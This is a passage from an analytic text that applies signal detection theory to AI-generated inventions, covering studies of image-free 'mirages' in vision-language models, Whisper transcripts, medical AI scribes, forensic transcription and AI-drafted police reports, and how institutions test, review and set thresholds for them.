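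Combining TC-LIA with the answering model's own classification and some simpler measurements raised the in-domain figure to 87.6 per cent, which corresponds to a rise in d' from about 0.9 to 1.6 (author's calculation). The classification alone had reached 76.0 per cent, so TC-LIA and the classification evidently contain different information.

### Mirages when the correct picture is present

A model can also ignore a valid picture and answer from the wording of the question, which a detection test counts as a hit. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases inside two open models. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the picture, and genuine if the model said it could not answer without the picture. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal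 activations.

Probes that used only the activations with the picture present were right 57 to 81 per cent of the time on matched pairs of reworded questions, where chance is 50 per cent. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the picture were right up to 97 per cent of the time, but they could succeed just by recognising that the model had declined to answer without the picture, because the label depends on whether it declined.

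Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. The model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. Removing giveaway wording from training data might fix the first cause but not the second. They call this a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational.

Ahmed and colleagues adapted the released code to detect invalid pictures. The adapted code had a mirage rate of 13.1 per cent and a false abstention rate of 26.8 per cent. Both rates were lower with the second stage of TIDE alone, at 6.4 and 22.2 per cent.

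### How errors by the judge distort d'

Ahmed and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.5 to decide whether each free-text reply was a mirage. It read the question, the reply and a short caption of the picture. To check this judge, two people labelled 420 replies to invalid pictures, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge's agreement with the final labels had an overall kappa of 0.628, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.91 for blank pictures, 0.60 for in-domain pictures and 0.37 for out-of-domain ones. The two people also found wrong pictures difficult, disagreeing about 46 of 140 in-domain replies but only 13 of 140 replies to blank pictures.

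The judge caught 95.7 per cent of the replies that people called mirages, but only 60.4 per cent of the replies it flagged were mirages by the human labels. The effect on the false-alarm rate is

measured rate = r × FA + f × (1 − FA)

where r is the share of real mirages that the judge flags and f is the share of other replies that it flags by mistake. False flags matter most when real mirages are rare. Suppose f is 2 per cent. A true false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would then appear as 2.4 per cent, and the d' of 3.70 for blank pictures would fall to 3.03. A true rate of 24.4 per cent would appear as 24.9 per cent, and d' would barely change (author's calculations). A few bad verdicts can therefore hide much of a real improvement.

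The judge's errors varied by model, so they could change how models ranked against each other. For the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge's mirage rate was 44.8 per cent and the rate estimated from human labels was 39.4 per cent. For TIDE, the rates were 13.9 and 11.8 per cent. Using the human rates raises d' by about 0.1 for both models, so their order stays the same. But for a version trained with the two stages in reverse order, the judge's rate was 51.4 per cent and the human rate 22.4 per cent, which changes d' by 0.8. This version ranks below the original model on the judge's labels but above it on the human labels. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from unreadable replies, which the judge counted as mirages and the human labellers did not.

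The definition of a mirage matters even more for in-domain pictures. The main judge does not count an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage. A second judge, adapted from *Mirage*, reads only the reply and counts any answer as a mirage unless it includes an admission that the picture is missing or unsuitable. Under this second judge, the original model has an in-domain d' of 0.5, and the second stage of TIDE alone raises it to 1.7 (author's calculation), a large gain in sensitivity where the main judge showed an apparent loss. The second judge is less accurate, with a kappa of 0.468, and often misses a plain statement that the picture is unrelated. But its stricter definition is better for some uses, such as when a doctor asks about one patient's X-ray and would be misled by an accurate description of another's.

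Humans checked the judge's verdicts only on replies to blank and wrong images. The miss rates, which affect d' as much as the false-alarm rates do, depend on its unchecked verdicts on replies to valid images, the signal trials. A tester with time to label 400 replies by hand should therefore take some of them from signal trials.

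## Invented text in clinical transcription

In a clinic, null inputs usually occur as pauses in speech rather than as separate files, so laboratory rates of invented text on audio without speech do not measure how often a medical transcript contains an invented sentence. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, made the first large independent count of invented text, using recordings they ran through Whisper in 2023.

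### Speakers with and without aphasia

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. Interviewers asked 437 people to talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of this audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's online Whisper service.

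To find invented text, they transcribed every segment twice, in April and May 2023, because invented text often changed between runs while the transcript of real speech mostly stayed the same. They then checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added text about sticks dipped in egg wash.

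The team confirmed invented text in 187 segments (1.4 per cent). Many of these had it in only one run, so the rate per transcript was slightly lower, at 1.2 per cent (312 of 26,280; author's calculation). Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs. Stock phrases such as "thank you" seem especially likely to repeat.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 per cent of the 312 transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes appeared in 19 per cent of the 312; made-up names, relationships or illnesses appeared in 13 per cent; and false authority, such as thanks to viewers or a link to a website, appeared in 8 per cent. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

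### Pauses as noise trials

Whisper invented text in 92 of the 5,335 segments from speakers with aphasia (1.7 per cent) and 95 of the 7,805 from the control group (1.2 per cent). A voice activity detector found no voice in 41 per cent of the audio from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15 per cent for the controls. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that longer pauses explain the higher rate of invented text for speakers with aphasia.

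In signal detection terms, a pause is a noise trial, and text written during it is a false alarm. If a recogniser writes something during 2 per cent of pauses, a recording with five pauses has a 10 per cent chance of containing invented text, and one with 20 pauses has a 33 per cent chance (author's example, assuming independent pauses). The recogniser has the same d' and c in both recordings, but the risk is higher for a patient who hesitates more because there are more pauses in which a false alarm can occur.

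This effect alone does not account for the AphasiaBank results. Segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 6.8 seconds without a voice, and control segments averaged 1.3 seconds. If inventions depended only on pause length, they would have been about five times as common in the aphasia group, not 1.4 times. Per hour of pauses, Whisper invented text in about nine segments from speakers with aphasia and 34 from controls (author's calculation).

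Part of the reason may be that Whisper pads short clips to 30 seconds, which left a typical segment from either group with more than 20 seconds without speech. This would also fit the fact that the invented text usually came after the speaker's real words.

Koenecke and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Longer pauses and more words both made inventions more likely, but speakers with aphasia said fewer words per segment (12 against 16). By the author's calculation from the published coefficients, the two effects almost cancel out for these speakers. When the researchers compared segments with similar pauses, speaking speeds and speakers, the aphasia group still had more inventions. Something else about the speech must therefore matter, perhaps unclear or broken-off words.

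### Retests and rival services

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 segments to Whisper again, and it invented text in only 12. The service had evidently improved on these segments, since it had invented text in 125 of them in both earlier runs and, if unchanged, would probably have done so in at least about that many again (author's calculation). Some improvement was likely on any retest, because the team had chosen these segments for Whisper's earlier failures. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, the team found one new invention. The sample is too small to show how far the overall rate had fallen, since one in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.2 per cent.

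Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments on which Whisper had invented text through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favours the rivals, because the segments were ones on which Whisper failed, and other recognisers may fail on different ones. Barański and colleagues have since found that other recognisers also invent text.

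### The Associated Press investigation

An Associated Press article by Burke and Schellmann (2024), *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, made Whisper's invented text widely known. Schellmann also co-authored Koenecke's study, so the article is not fully independent of it.

The article quotes examples of invented text, including a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics" and a remark that three people a speaker had mentioned were Black. None of its examples comes from an identified patient's consultation. It also reports estimates from people who used Whisper in their work. A researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, an engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

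These estimates are for whole recordings, whereas the 1.4 per cent reported by Koenecke and colleagues is for segments of about 11 seconds. If each segment had a 1.2 per cent chance of containing an invention, a 25-minute recording would have an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one (author's calculation, assuming independent segments). The researcher's eight in ten is therefore about what one would expect at the AphasiaBank rate for meetings of that length.

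Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The tool erased the original audio, for what Nabla called data safety reasons. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer. Without the audio, nobody can check later whether a sentence in the transcript was a hit or a false alarm.

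### How the makers responded

Two days after the article, Nabla (2024) replied in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that it had retrained Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical audio. The company added that the transcript never goes directly into the patient's record. Its software drafts a note, splits it into single facts and uses a language model to check each fact against the transcript and the patient's background. Clinicians could also keep the audio if their employer and the patient agreed.

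The fact check should remove some of the text that the software invents when writing the note. It is much less useful against text that the speech recogniser invents, because that text is already in the transcript, which will appear to confirm it.

In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Nabla (2024) reported that its recogniser invented no text on the 187 AphasiaBank segments. Reviewers compared its output with the human transcripts three times. This result is weak evidence, because by December 2023 OpenAI's service invented text in only 12 of the same segments. Nabla also gave no figure for missed speech.

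OpenAI has since released new transcription models. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that one of them produced about 90 per cent fewer inventions than the second version of Whisper in an internal test with background noise and silence. The model also had lower word error rates on two collections of ordinary speech, so it probably did not reduce inventions by leaving out much of what people said.

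How much d' improved depends on the starting false-alarm rate, which OpenAI did not publish. If the hit rate stayed the same, a fall in false alarms from 90 to 9 per cent would raise d' by 2.6, while a fall from 10 to 1 per cent would raise it by 1.0 (author's calculation).

### Errors added when a model writes the note

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a medical note. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which has to be faithful to what people said, from writing the note, which also requires judgment about what to leave out. A note can therefore contain invented text even when the transcript is perfect.

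*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied only this second stage. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for relevant statements that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

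Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) contained inventions. Nearly a third of the inventions were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. The doctors rated 44 per cent of the inventions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 per cent), but only 17 per cent of the omissions were major.

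Neither percentage is an error rate as signal detection theory defines it. The 3.45 per cent is a share of all transcript sentences, including greetings and small talk that don't belong in a clinical note. If a quarter of the sentences were clinically relevant, the miss rate would be about 14 per cent (author's example). The 1.47 per cent is a share of what GPT-4 wrote, whereas a false-alarm rate would be a share of its opportunities to invent something.

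The choice of denominator also makes published rates hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates of invention from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Asgari and colleagues' rate would be much higher per note than per sentence. If the 191 inventions were scattered at random, about 35 per cent of the notes would contain at least one (author's calculation).

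The comparisons between set-ups are more useful here because each used the same 25 consultations. The table shows the number of errors before and after three changes.

| Change to the set-up | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| New style rules and an "unknown" option (major errors only) | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 9 → 54 | 138 → 235 |
| Writing rules and fixed headings for notes in JSON | 4 → 3 | 191 → 54 |

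Extracting facts first raised both omissions and inventions, so it made GPT-4 worse at separating what belonged in the note from what did not. The other two changes lowered both, although there were so few inventions that their decline could be chance. By contrast, the prompt with the new style rules produced fewer omissions than the original prompt but slightly more inventions, as would happen if the model had become more likely to include things whether or not they belonged.

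Asgari and colleagues, who were testing prompts for their own product, conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people. They compare one major invention and ten major omissions in 25 notes with an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. If the earlier estimate includes minor errors, as it appears to, the fairer figure for the same set-up is 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly better than the human figure of four.

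### Errors in complete scribes

Tests of complete scribes measure the combined result of both stages. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined three commercial products and compiled 618 error findings, some describing the same mistake. The title gives their headline error rate. They used 142 consultations, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). In one consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then changed to a wrist brace, but a scribe recorded the splint as applied. A crude check against the transcript could miss this mistake because the clinician mentioned the splint.

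Some errors arise before any software is involved. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a 2026 study of simulated consultations, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into their notes. These included one of the four statements that the interpreters had added. Such a statement is false, but it isn't invented output, because an interpreter said it.

The balance between inventions and omissions varies with the task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video and sound to take simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 data points, 36 were wrong and 10 were missing. But many of the 36 were misrecorded details, such as a wrong date of birth or tablet strength, and a detection test would count these errors as hits.

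Studies in working clinics have mostly relied on ratings. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 notes by a scribe with clinicians' notes for the same appointments. The scribe's notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) and higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). A more liberal criterion for including statements would produce this pattern, though 18 pairs are too few to establish it.

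In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited their own notes found that inventions and omissions were infrequent. A busy clinician checking from memory may overlook both, and omissions are probably harder to notice. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial in which two scribes improved some measures of burnout but still made clinically significant errors.

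Few of these studies establish which stage caused an error. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* calls for research on how speech recognition accuracy affects errors in the note.

### Ontario's procurement test and British guidance

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test that the province used to choose AI scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors. Nine invented content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses, or blood tests that the doctor had not ordered. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Seventeen left key details about the patient's mental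 health out of at least one note, and six of these left them out of both.

If the two notes from each product were equally likely to contain an invention, nine of 20 products implies a rate of about 26 per cent per note (author's calculation). This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few products. It may also be too low, because the companies ran the recordings themselves and could have submitted their best attempt, though they had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

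Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of the score, compared with 30 per cent for a company's presence in Ontario. A product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias controls more weight.

The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, told the broadcaster CHCH that the errors had occurred only in testing and that doctors would always review the notes. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit covered scribes from 2024 and that newer ones are better. He may well be right, but the audit did not retest the approved products, which Ontario's health providers have been able to buy through the scheme since April 2025. The province's guidelines tell doctors to review each note, but the software was not required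 to make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding this confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to study whether it was feasible.

The auditor held up Britain as an example. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. Either NHS organisations are not following the guidance or regulation means different things in the two accounts. Stanciuc also reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found wrong drug names and diagnoses in scribes' output.

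### Measuring a scribe's sensitivity and criterion

None of these sources provides both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so d' and c can't be calculated from any of them. The table shows how close the main sources come to providing both rates.

| Source | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | No count of missed speech | Inventions counted, but not the pauses |
| Burke and Schellmann | None | Estimates per recording or hour |
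| Nabla | None | Zero inventions, but on clips with speech |
| Salama | None | Relative reduction only |
| Asgari and colleagues | Omissions counted, but not all relevant facts | Inventions counted, but not the opportunities |
| Fox and colleagues | Not recoverable from a count of errors | Not recoverable from a count of errors |
| Auditor General of Ontario | About 43% for mental-health details, all products pooled | Inventions counted, but not the opportunities |
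| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | At most 99.5% | Number of fields that should be blank unknown |

A hospital could measure a scribe's hit and false-alarm rates by writing its own test consultations. For each one, it would list ten facts that the speakers state and ten plausible facts that never come up, such as an allergy to penicillin or a referral for therapy. Stated facts are signal trials and unstated ones are noise trials, so 20 consultations would give 200 of each. If a scribe mentioned 184 of the stated facts and six of the unstated ones, its d' would be 3.2 and its c would be 0.2 (author's example, with the log-linear correction).

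The list would miss invented statements that nobody thought to include, so the hospital should also count all unsupported statements per note. Testing the scribe's note-writing stage on a correct transcript would show how many errors remain when speech recognition is perfect. The consultations should include long pauses and patients with impaired speech, and the hospital should keep the recordings.

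## Invented text in police and court transcription

A doctor who finds a strange sentence in a note was at the consultation and may remember what was said. When police secretly record a suspect, the people who know what was said may have good reasons to keep quiet, and a jury may have to rely on a transcript by someone who wasn't there. The sound is also usually much worse, because the microphone is hidden and often far from the speakers, who talk over each other and over background noise.

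### Transcribers who know what to expect

Fraser, in *Transcription of indistinct forensic recordings*, points out that speech in these recordings can be unintelligible to anyone without prior knowledge or expectations of its content. In many countries, the officers investigating the case transcribe the recordings. Love and Wright (2021), in *Specifying challenges in transcribing covert recordings*, object that these officers are not trained in transcription and have a stake in the transcript's content.

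Expectations can help listeners recognise words that were spoken, but they can also make listeners hear words that weren't. When a listener knows a case well, a covert recording may contain both words the listener can predict and noise that resembles speech. In Laloyaux and colleagues' experiment, this combination made hallucination-prone listeners readier to respond, though the result may not apply to police officers in general. An experimenter could test this by suggesting the right words for some passages and the wrong words for others, then counting how often listeners accept each kind of suggestion. Jurors who read a transcript before hearing the recording are in much the same position as these listeners, because they have also been given words to expect.

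### A band rehearsal as a substitute for covert audio

Researchers can't score a transcript of a real covert recording if nobody can confirm the words. Loakes (2022), in *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription*, therefore used 44 seconds of a band rehearsal that one of the speakers had streamed from a phone. Four people talk, sometimes at once, over the noise of instruments. Loakes had access to the video and checked the 116-word transcript with one of the speakers. For comparison, the study used eight seconds of a woman speaking clearly into a phone.

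The programs performed well on the clear recording and badly on the rehearsal. An online service from the Bavarian Archive for Speech Signals returned an error message instead of a transcript. Descript, an editing program, wrote three words, one of them slightly wrong. WebMINNI, which labels stretches of sound as speech sounds, silence or non-human noise, labelled the words "are we fine to go there" as non-human noise and four trumpet notes as the speech sound "h". No single threshold could have corrected both mistakes, because the program evidently rated the trumpet as more like speech than the spoken words.

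Loakes also tried forced alignment, in which the user supplies a transcript and the program works out when each word occurs. The program placed "from the top" over drumming and laughter. A forced aligner has to put every word somewhere, so it can't mark a word as absent, just as a language model filling in a form with required fields can't leave one blank. A lawyer who sees the words lined up with the sound could mistake this for confirmation that the transcript is right.

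*Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024) repeated the test with eight commercial systems. The table shows the results for the rehearsal with uncompressed (.wav) files. The author calculated the last column by subtraction.

| System | Words written | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, March 2023 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Whisper, June 2023 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
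| Whisper, August 2023 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Descript, August 2023 | 59 | 31 | 28 |
| Sonix | 53 | 20 | 33 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33 | 17 | 16 |
| AssemblyAI | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 29 | 11 | 18 |
| Deepgram | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| Google Cloud | 0 | – | – |

In March, Whisper left out more than four-fifths of the words, including everything the men said, but Loakes counted every word it wrote as correct. In June it wrote 37 more correct words than in March, and 22 wrong ones. A more liberal criterion would produce this pattern, but Loakes ran the later versions through a different app, so other things may have changed too. The August version wrote three fewer correct words than June's and 19 more wrong ones. But on a compressed (.mp3) copy of the same recording, the August version got more words right than June's, 57 against 49.

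Most of the wrong words appear where somebody was speaking, so they are not strictly false alarms, but they can be entirely unlike what the person said. When one musician asked whether another would give a hand signal, Sonix wrote "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" Whisper turned a question about a drum fill into "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" In a criminal case, a line about the High Court could easily be mistaken for evidence.

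The word error rates in the study do not distinguish missing words from invented ones. They give the share of the 116 words that each system failed to transcribe correctly, which is 81.9 per cent for both AssemblyAI and the March version of Whisper, although AssemblyAI wrote 11 wrong words and Whisper wrote none. Loakes suggests that a nearly empty transcript may be useful in forensic work because it contains little that could be wrong.

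One short recording is not enough to show which system is best, and these versions date from 2023. Newer recognisers may do better on such audio, though Barański and colleagues found invented text in the output of seven modern ones even on earnings calls, which are much easier to transcribe.

Loakes also summarises several tests by Lauren Harrington and colleagues. In one, 12 systems transcribed 18 indistinct British utterances, and their output matched between 13.9 and 70 per cent of the true transcript. One system turned "chicken tikka masala" into "she can take". In another test, of recognisers for police interviews, Amazon's word error rate for speakers of standard southern English was 13.9 per cent in studio recordings and 15.4 per cent with added noise. Rev AI's rate for noisy recordings of West Yorkshire speakers was 42.5 per cent. Even in clear recordings of 99 people with the same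 accent, Amazon's rate ranged from 11 to 33 per cent. A system's average error rate may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy for a particular suspect.

### How human transcribers compare

In an experiment by Fraser, Loakes and colleagues, 40 people transcribed part of the same rehearsal. The best 11 got between 50 and 62 per cent of it right. Whisper's best run got 50 per cent right, so it may have done better than most of the 40 people if its extract was as difficult as theirs.

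Loakes nevertheless recommends human transcription with a systematic method, and Harrington concluded that people transcribe indistinct audio more effectively from scratch than by correcting a machine's transcript. The share of correct words is not enough to judge a transcriber, because someone who gets half the words right and leaves the rest blank is much safer to rely on than someone who guesses the rest. Loakes doesn't report how many wrong words the 40 people wrote, so we don't know whether they were more cautious than Whisper.

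### Marking a passage inaudible

When human transcribers can hear speech but can't make out the words, they conventionally write "[inaudible]" or "[unintelligible]" rather than guess. A blank could mean silence or missed speech, but with the mark, readers know that words are missing and where to listen for them.

The systems that Loakes tested offered only partial substitutes for the inaudible mark. Google Cloud rejected the whole rehearsal with an error message. The Bavarian service's error message gave a bad signal or an empty one as possible reasons, the two cases that the inaudible mark distinguishes. Sonix displayed a warning that its accuracy might be low but still produced the line about the High Court. The March version of Whisper left out most of the conversation, and the only sign of a gap was one ellipsis.

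A developer could program the software to write "[inaudible]" in place of the recogniser's words when a voice activity detector finds speech but the recogniser assigns those words a low probability. This would catch some wrong words, but not invented text to which Whisper assigns a high probability.

Testing the feature requires another kind of noise trial, in which people speak but nobody can recover the words. One way to make such trials is to record a conversation with both a close microphone and a hidden one. The close recording supplies the true words, and a panel of listeners who haven't heard it decides which passages of the hidden recording are intelligible. Suppose a recogniser writes words for 90 of 100 intelligible passages and 70 of 100 unintelligible ones. With the log-linear correction, its d' is 0.74 and its c is −0.89 (author's example). It distinguishes the two kinds of passage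 poorly and is strongly biased towards writing words. Audio without speech should remain a separate group, for which the correct output is empty.

### Police reports from body-worn cameras

A body-worn camera is closer to the conversation than a hidden microphone, but it also records the other sounds at the scene. Draft One, a product of the camera maker Axon, turns this audio into a draft police report, which the officer edits and signs. Code Four, a rival, also uses the video. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant whose AI tool wrote a report in eight seconds from the voices and radio chatter his camera had recorded. The draft included another officer's remark about the colour of a car, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. He would have needed to check the recording to tell whether he had missed the remark or the tool had invented it.

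The best-known error in such a report comes from Utah, and the published accounts conflict. *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (The Park Record, 2025) reports that Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council in late October about a report from West Jordan, where his son-in-law is an officer. Sever recalled reading that the officer had turned into a frog and that a magic book had begun granting wishes. He attributed this to "Harry Potter" being on in the background. Heber City began a trial of Draft One and Code Four in early November.

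FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* places the incident in Heber City in December and names the film as *The Princess and the Frog*, citing Heber City sergeant Rick Keel. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats this version. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) adds that Draft One wrote the report, but FOX 13 did not say which product was responsible.

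Sever told the story before Heber City had the software, so it most likely began with a single incident in West Jordan and changed as people retold it. There may also have been two similar incidents. Film dialogue probably got into a police report somewhere in Utah, but neither outlet published the report or the recording.

If so, this fault differed from inventing words over silence. The film contained real speech, so a recogniser that transcribed it scored a hit. The mistake was attributing the words to events at the scene, much as the hallucinating patients in the 1991 memory study attributed their own answers to the experimenter. A voice activity detector would not help, because it would correctly detect speech. The software would need to distinguish people in the room from voices on a television. A test of this would use live conversation as signal trials and films, radio and television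 as noise trials.

In a memo that GeekWire obtained, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, described an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. It is unclear from the memo whether the software invented the officer or mistranscribed a name from the radio.

These are single cases, and no error rate can be calculated from them. According to rawveg's *AI Writes the Police Report*, Axon says that about 600 departments have used Draft One for roughly 600,000 reports, but there is no matching count of errors. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) found no way to know even how many departments use AI tools to write reports. The cases that reach the news are also unrepresentative, because errors like the frog are easy to spot. SmarterArticles gives the example of a suspect who reached toward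 his waistband but is described in the report as reaching into it. A tired reviewer might miss that error, which could affect a shooting inquiry.

None of these cases involves a court hearing transcript. The closest evidence is the Associated Press investigation's estimate for public meetings. Harrington (2024) found a "huge research gap" on how transcripts for the criminal justice system are produced.

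### Can reviewers catch the errors?

Police forces that use these tools rely on officers and their supervisors to correct the drafts. SmarterArticles describes an experiment by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues in which 92 experienced supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, so their d' was about zero. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy but approved both kinds at the same rate. The accuracy gap was enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, or about 0.36 standard deviations (author's calculation).

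The accuracy result is suggestive but not firm. Its p-value was 0.038, and the supervisors also rated several other qualities, so chance could have produced one such difference. According to the ACLU of Oregon, the supervisors' overall quality ratings showed no reliable improvement from AI. Accuracy ratings also differ from a count of false statements, which would require comparing each report with the recording.

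Draft One has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into every draft and requires the officer to correct them before continuing. This could help measure how well officers review their drafts. Each planted error is a signal trial for the officer, and the share the officer corrects on first reading is a hit rate. Because the planted errors are obvious, this rate would overstate the share of subtle errors the officer catches. The Park Record reports that the sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered the setting essential but found that it reduced the time savings, and chose not to keep Draft One. Heber City had the setting turned off, and its chief did not know it existed.

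The draft may also prime reviewers. David Ferguson of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Park Record that an officer who reads an AI draft may absorb its version of events and later testify to it. Listening to the recording may not fully undo this, because the draft has shaped what the officer expects to hear in unclear passages. Officers who listened to those passages before reading the draft would avoid this problem, but the software would save them less time.

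### Rules on disclosure, drafts and review

By late 2026, the rules differed widely from place to place. King County's prosecutors have refused AI-assisted police narratives since September 2024. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* reproduces their memo, which requires that reports "be produced entirely by the authoring officer". Fair and Just Prosecution describes the office as the first in the country to announce such a ban.

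California allows police to write reports with generative AI but requires them to disclose its use on each report and keep the first draft, according to Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*. At least one other state requires officers to certify their reports. SmarterArticles reports that in August 2026, police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI tools, but the state had no law requiring them to disclose AI use or keep the draft. These rules cover police reports and do not set a standard for machine transcripts of covert recordings or court hearings.

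Draft One adds a statement that the officer used the software, has reviewed the report and is willing to testify to its accuracy. Where no law requires such a statement, a department can change it or turn it off. The software logs who used it and when, but doesn't keep the original draft. The digital rights group EFF points out that without the draft, nobody can tell which parts of the report the officer wrote and which the software wrote.

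Disclosure gives a defence lawyer reason to check the report, but keeping the first draft and the recording would also make it possible to measure errors. Comparing the two would show how many unsupported statements the software wrote. The signed report would then show how many of those the officer removed, and how many correct statements the officer deleted by mistake. A department that kept the draft and recording for a few hundred randomly chosen reports could publish the first measured error rates for its software and its reviewers.

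## Choosing an operating point for a clinic or a court

A hospital or police force that knows how often its software invents text and misses speech still has to choose a threshold. The best threshold depends on how much of the audio contains speech and how much harm each kind of error does.

### When writing something is worth the risk

Suppose a recogniser has some evidence, x, about a stretch of audio. Writing text when nobody spoke has a cost, C_FA, and writing nothing when somebody spoke has another, C_M. The expected cost of writing is C_FA times the probability that the audio contains no speech. The expected cost of leaving a blank is C_M times the probability that it does. Writing is the cheaper choice when

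P(signal | x) / P(noise | x) > C_FA / C_M

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the likelihood ratio times the odds of speech before anyone looked at the evidence. Moving those earlier odds to the right gives the optimal rule:

P(x | signal) / P(x | noise) > [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [C_FA / C_M]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this evidence is when speech is present than when it is absent. The first term on the right is the odds of noise to signal, which come from the base rate. If 95 per cent of the audio contains speech, these odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.05. The second term is the harm of an invention relative to that of a loss. The right side is called β.

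Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule from the values of all four outcomes. In that version, C_FA is the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm, and C_M is the difference between a hit and a miss. If both curves are normal and equally wide, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from their midpoint is exp(c × d'), so the best criterion is

c = ln(β) / d'

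The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the base rate and the costs shift the criterion independently. With a d' of 2, raising the share of speech from 50 to 95 per cent lowers the best c by about 1.5. Multiplying the cost of an invention by 19 would raise it by the same amount. The base rate matters because a strict threshold can prevent inventions only where there is no speech, so it mostly causes losses when almost all the audio is speech.

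The base rate and the costs of errors can favour different criteria. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are so rare that the base rate favours a strict criterion, but missing one would be so disastrous that the costs favour a liberal one.

The rule does not require normal curves. The slope of the ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best operating point is where the slope equals β. An appendix from the National Academies derives this result by minimising the combined burden of both errors.

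### A thousand windows of audio

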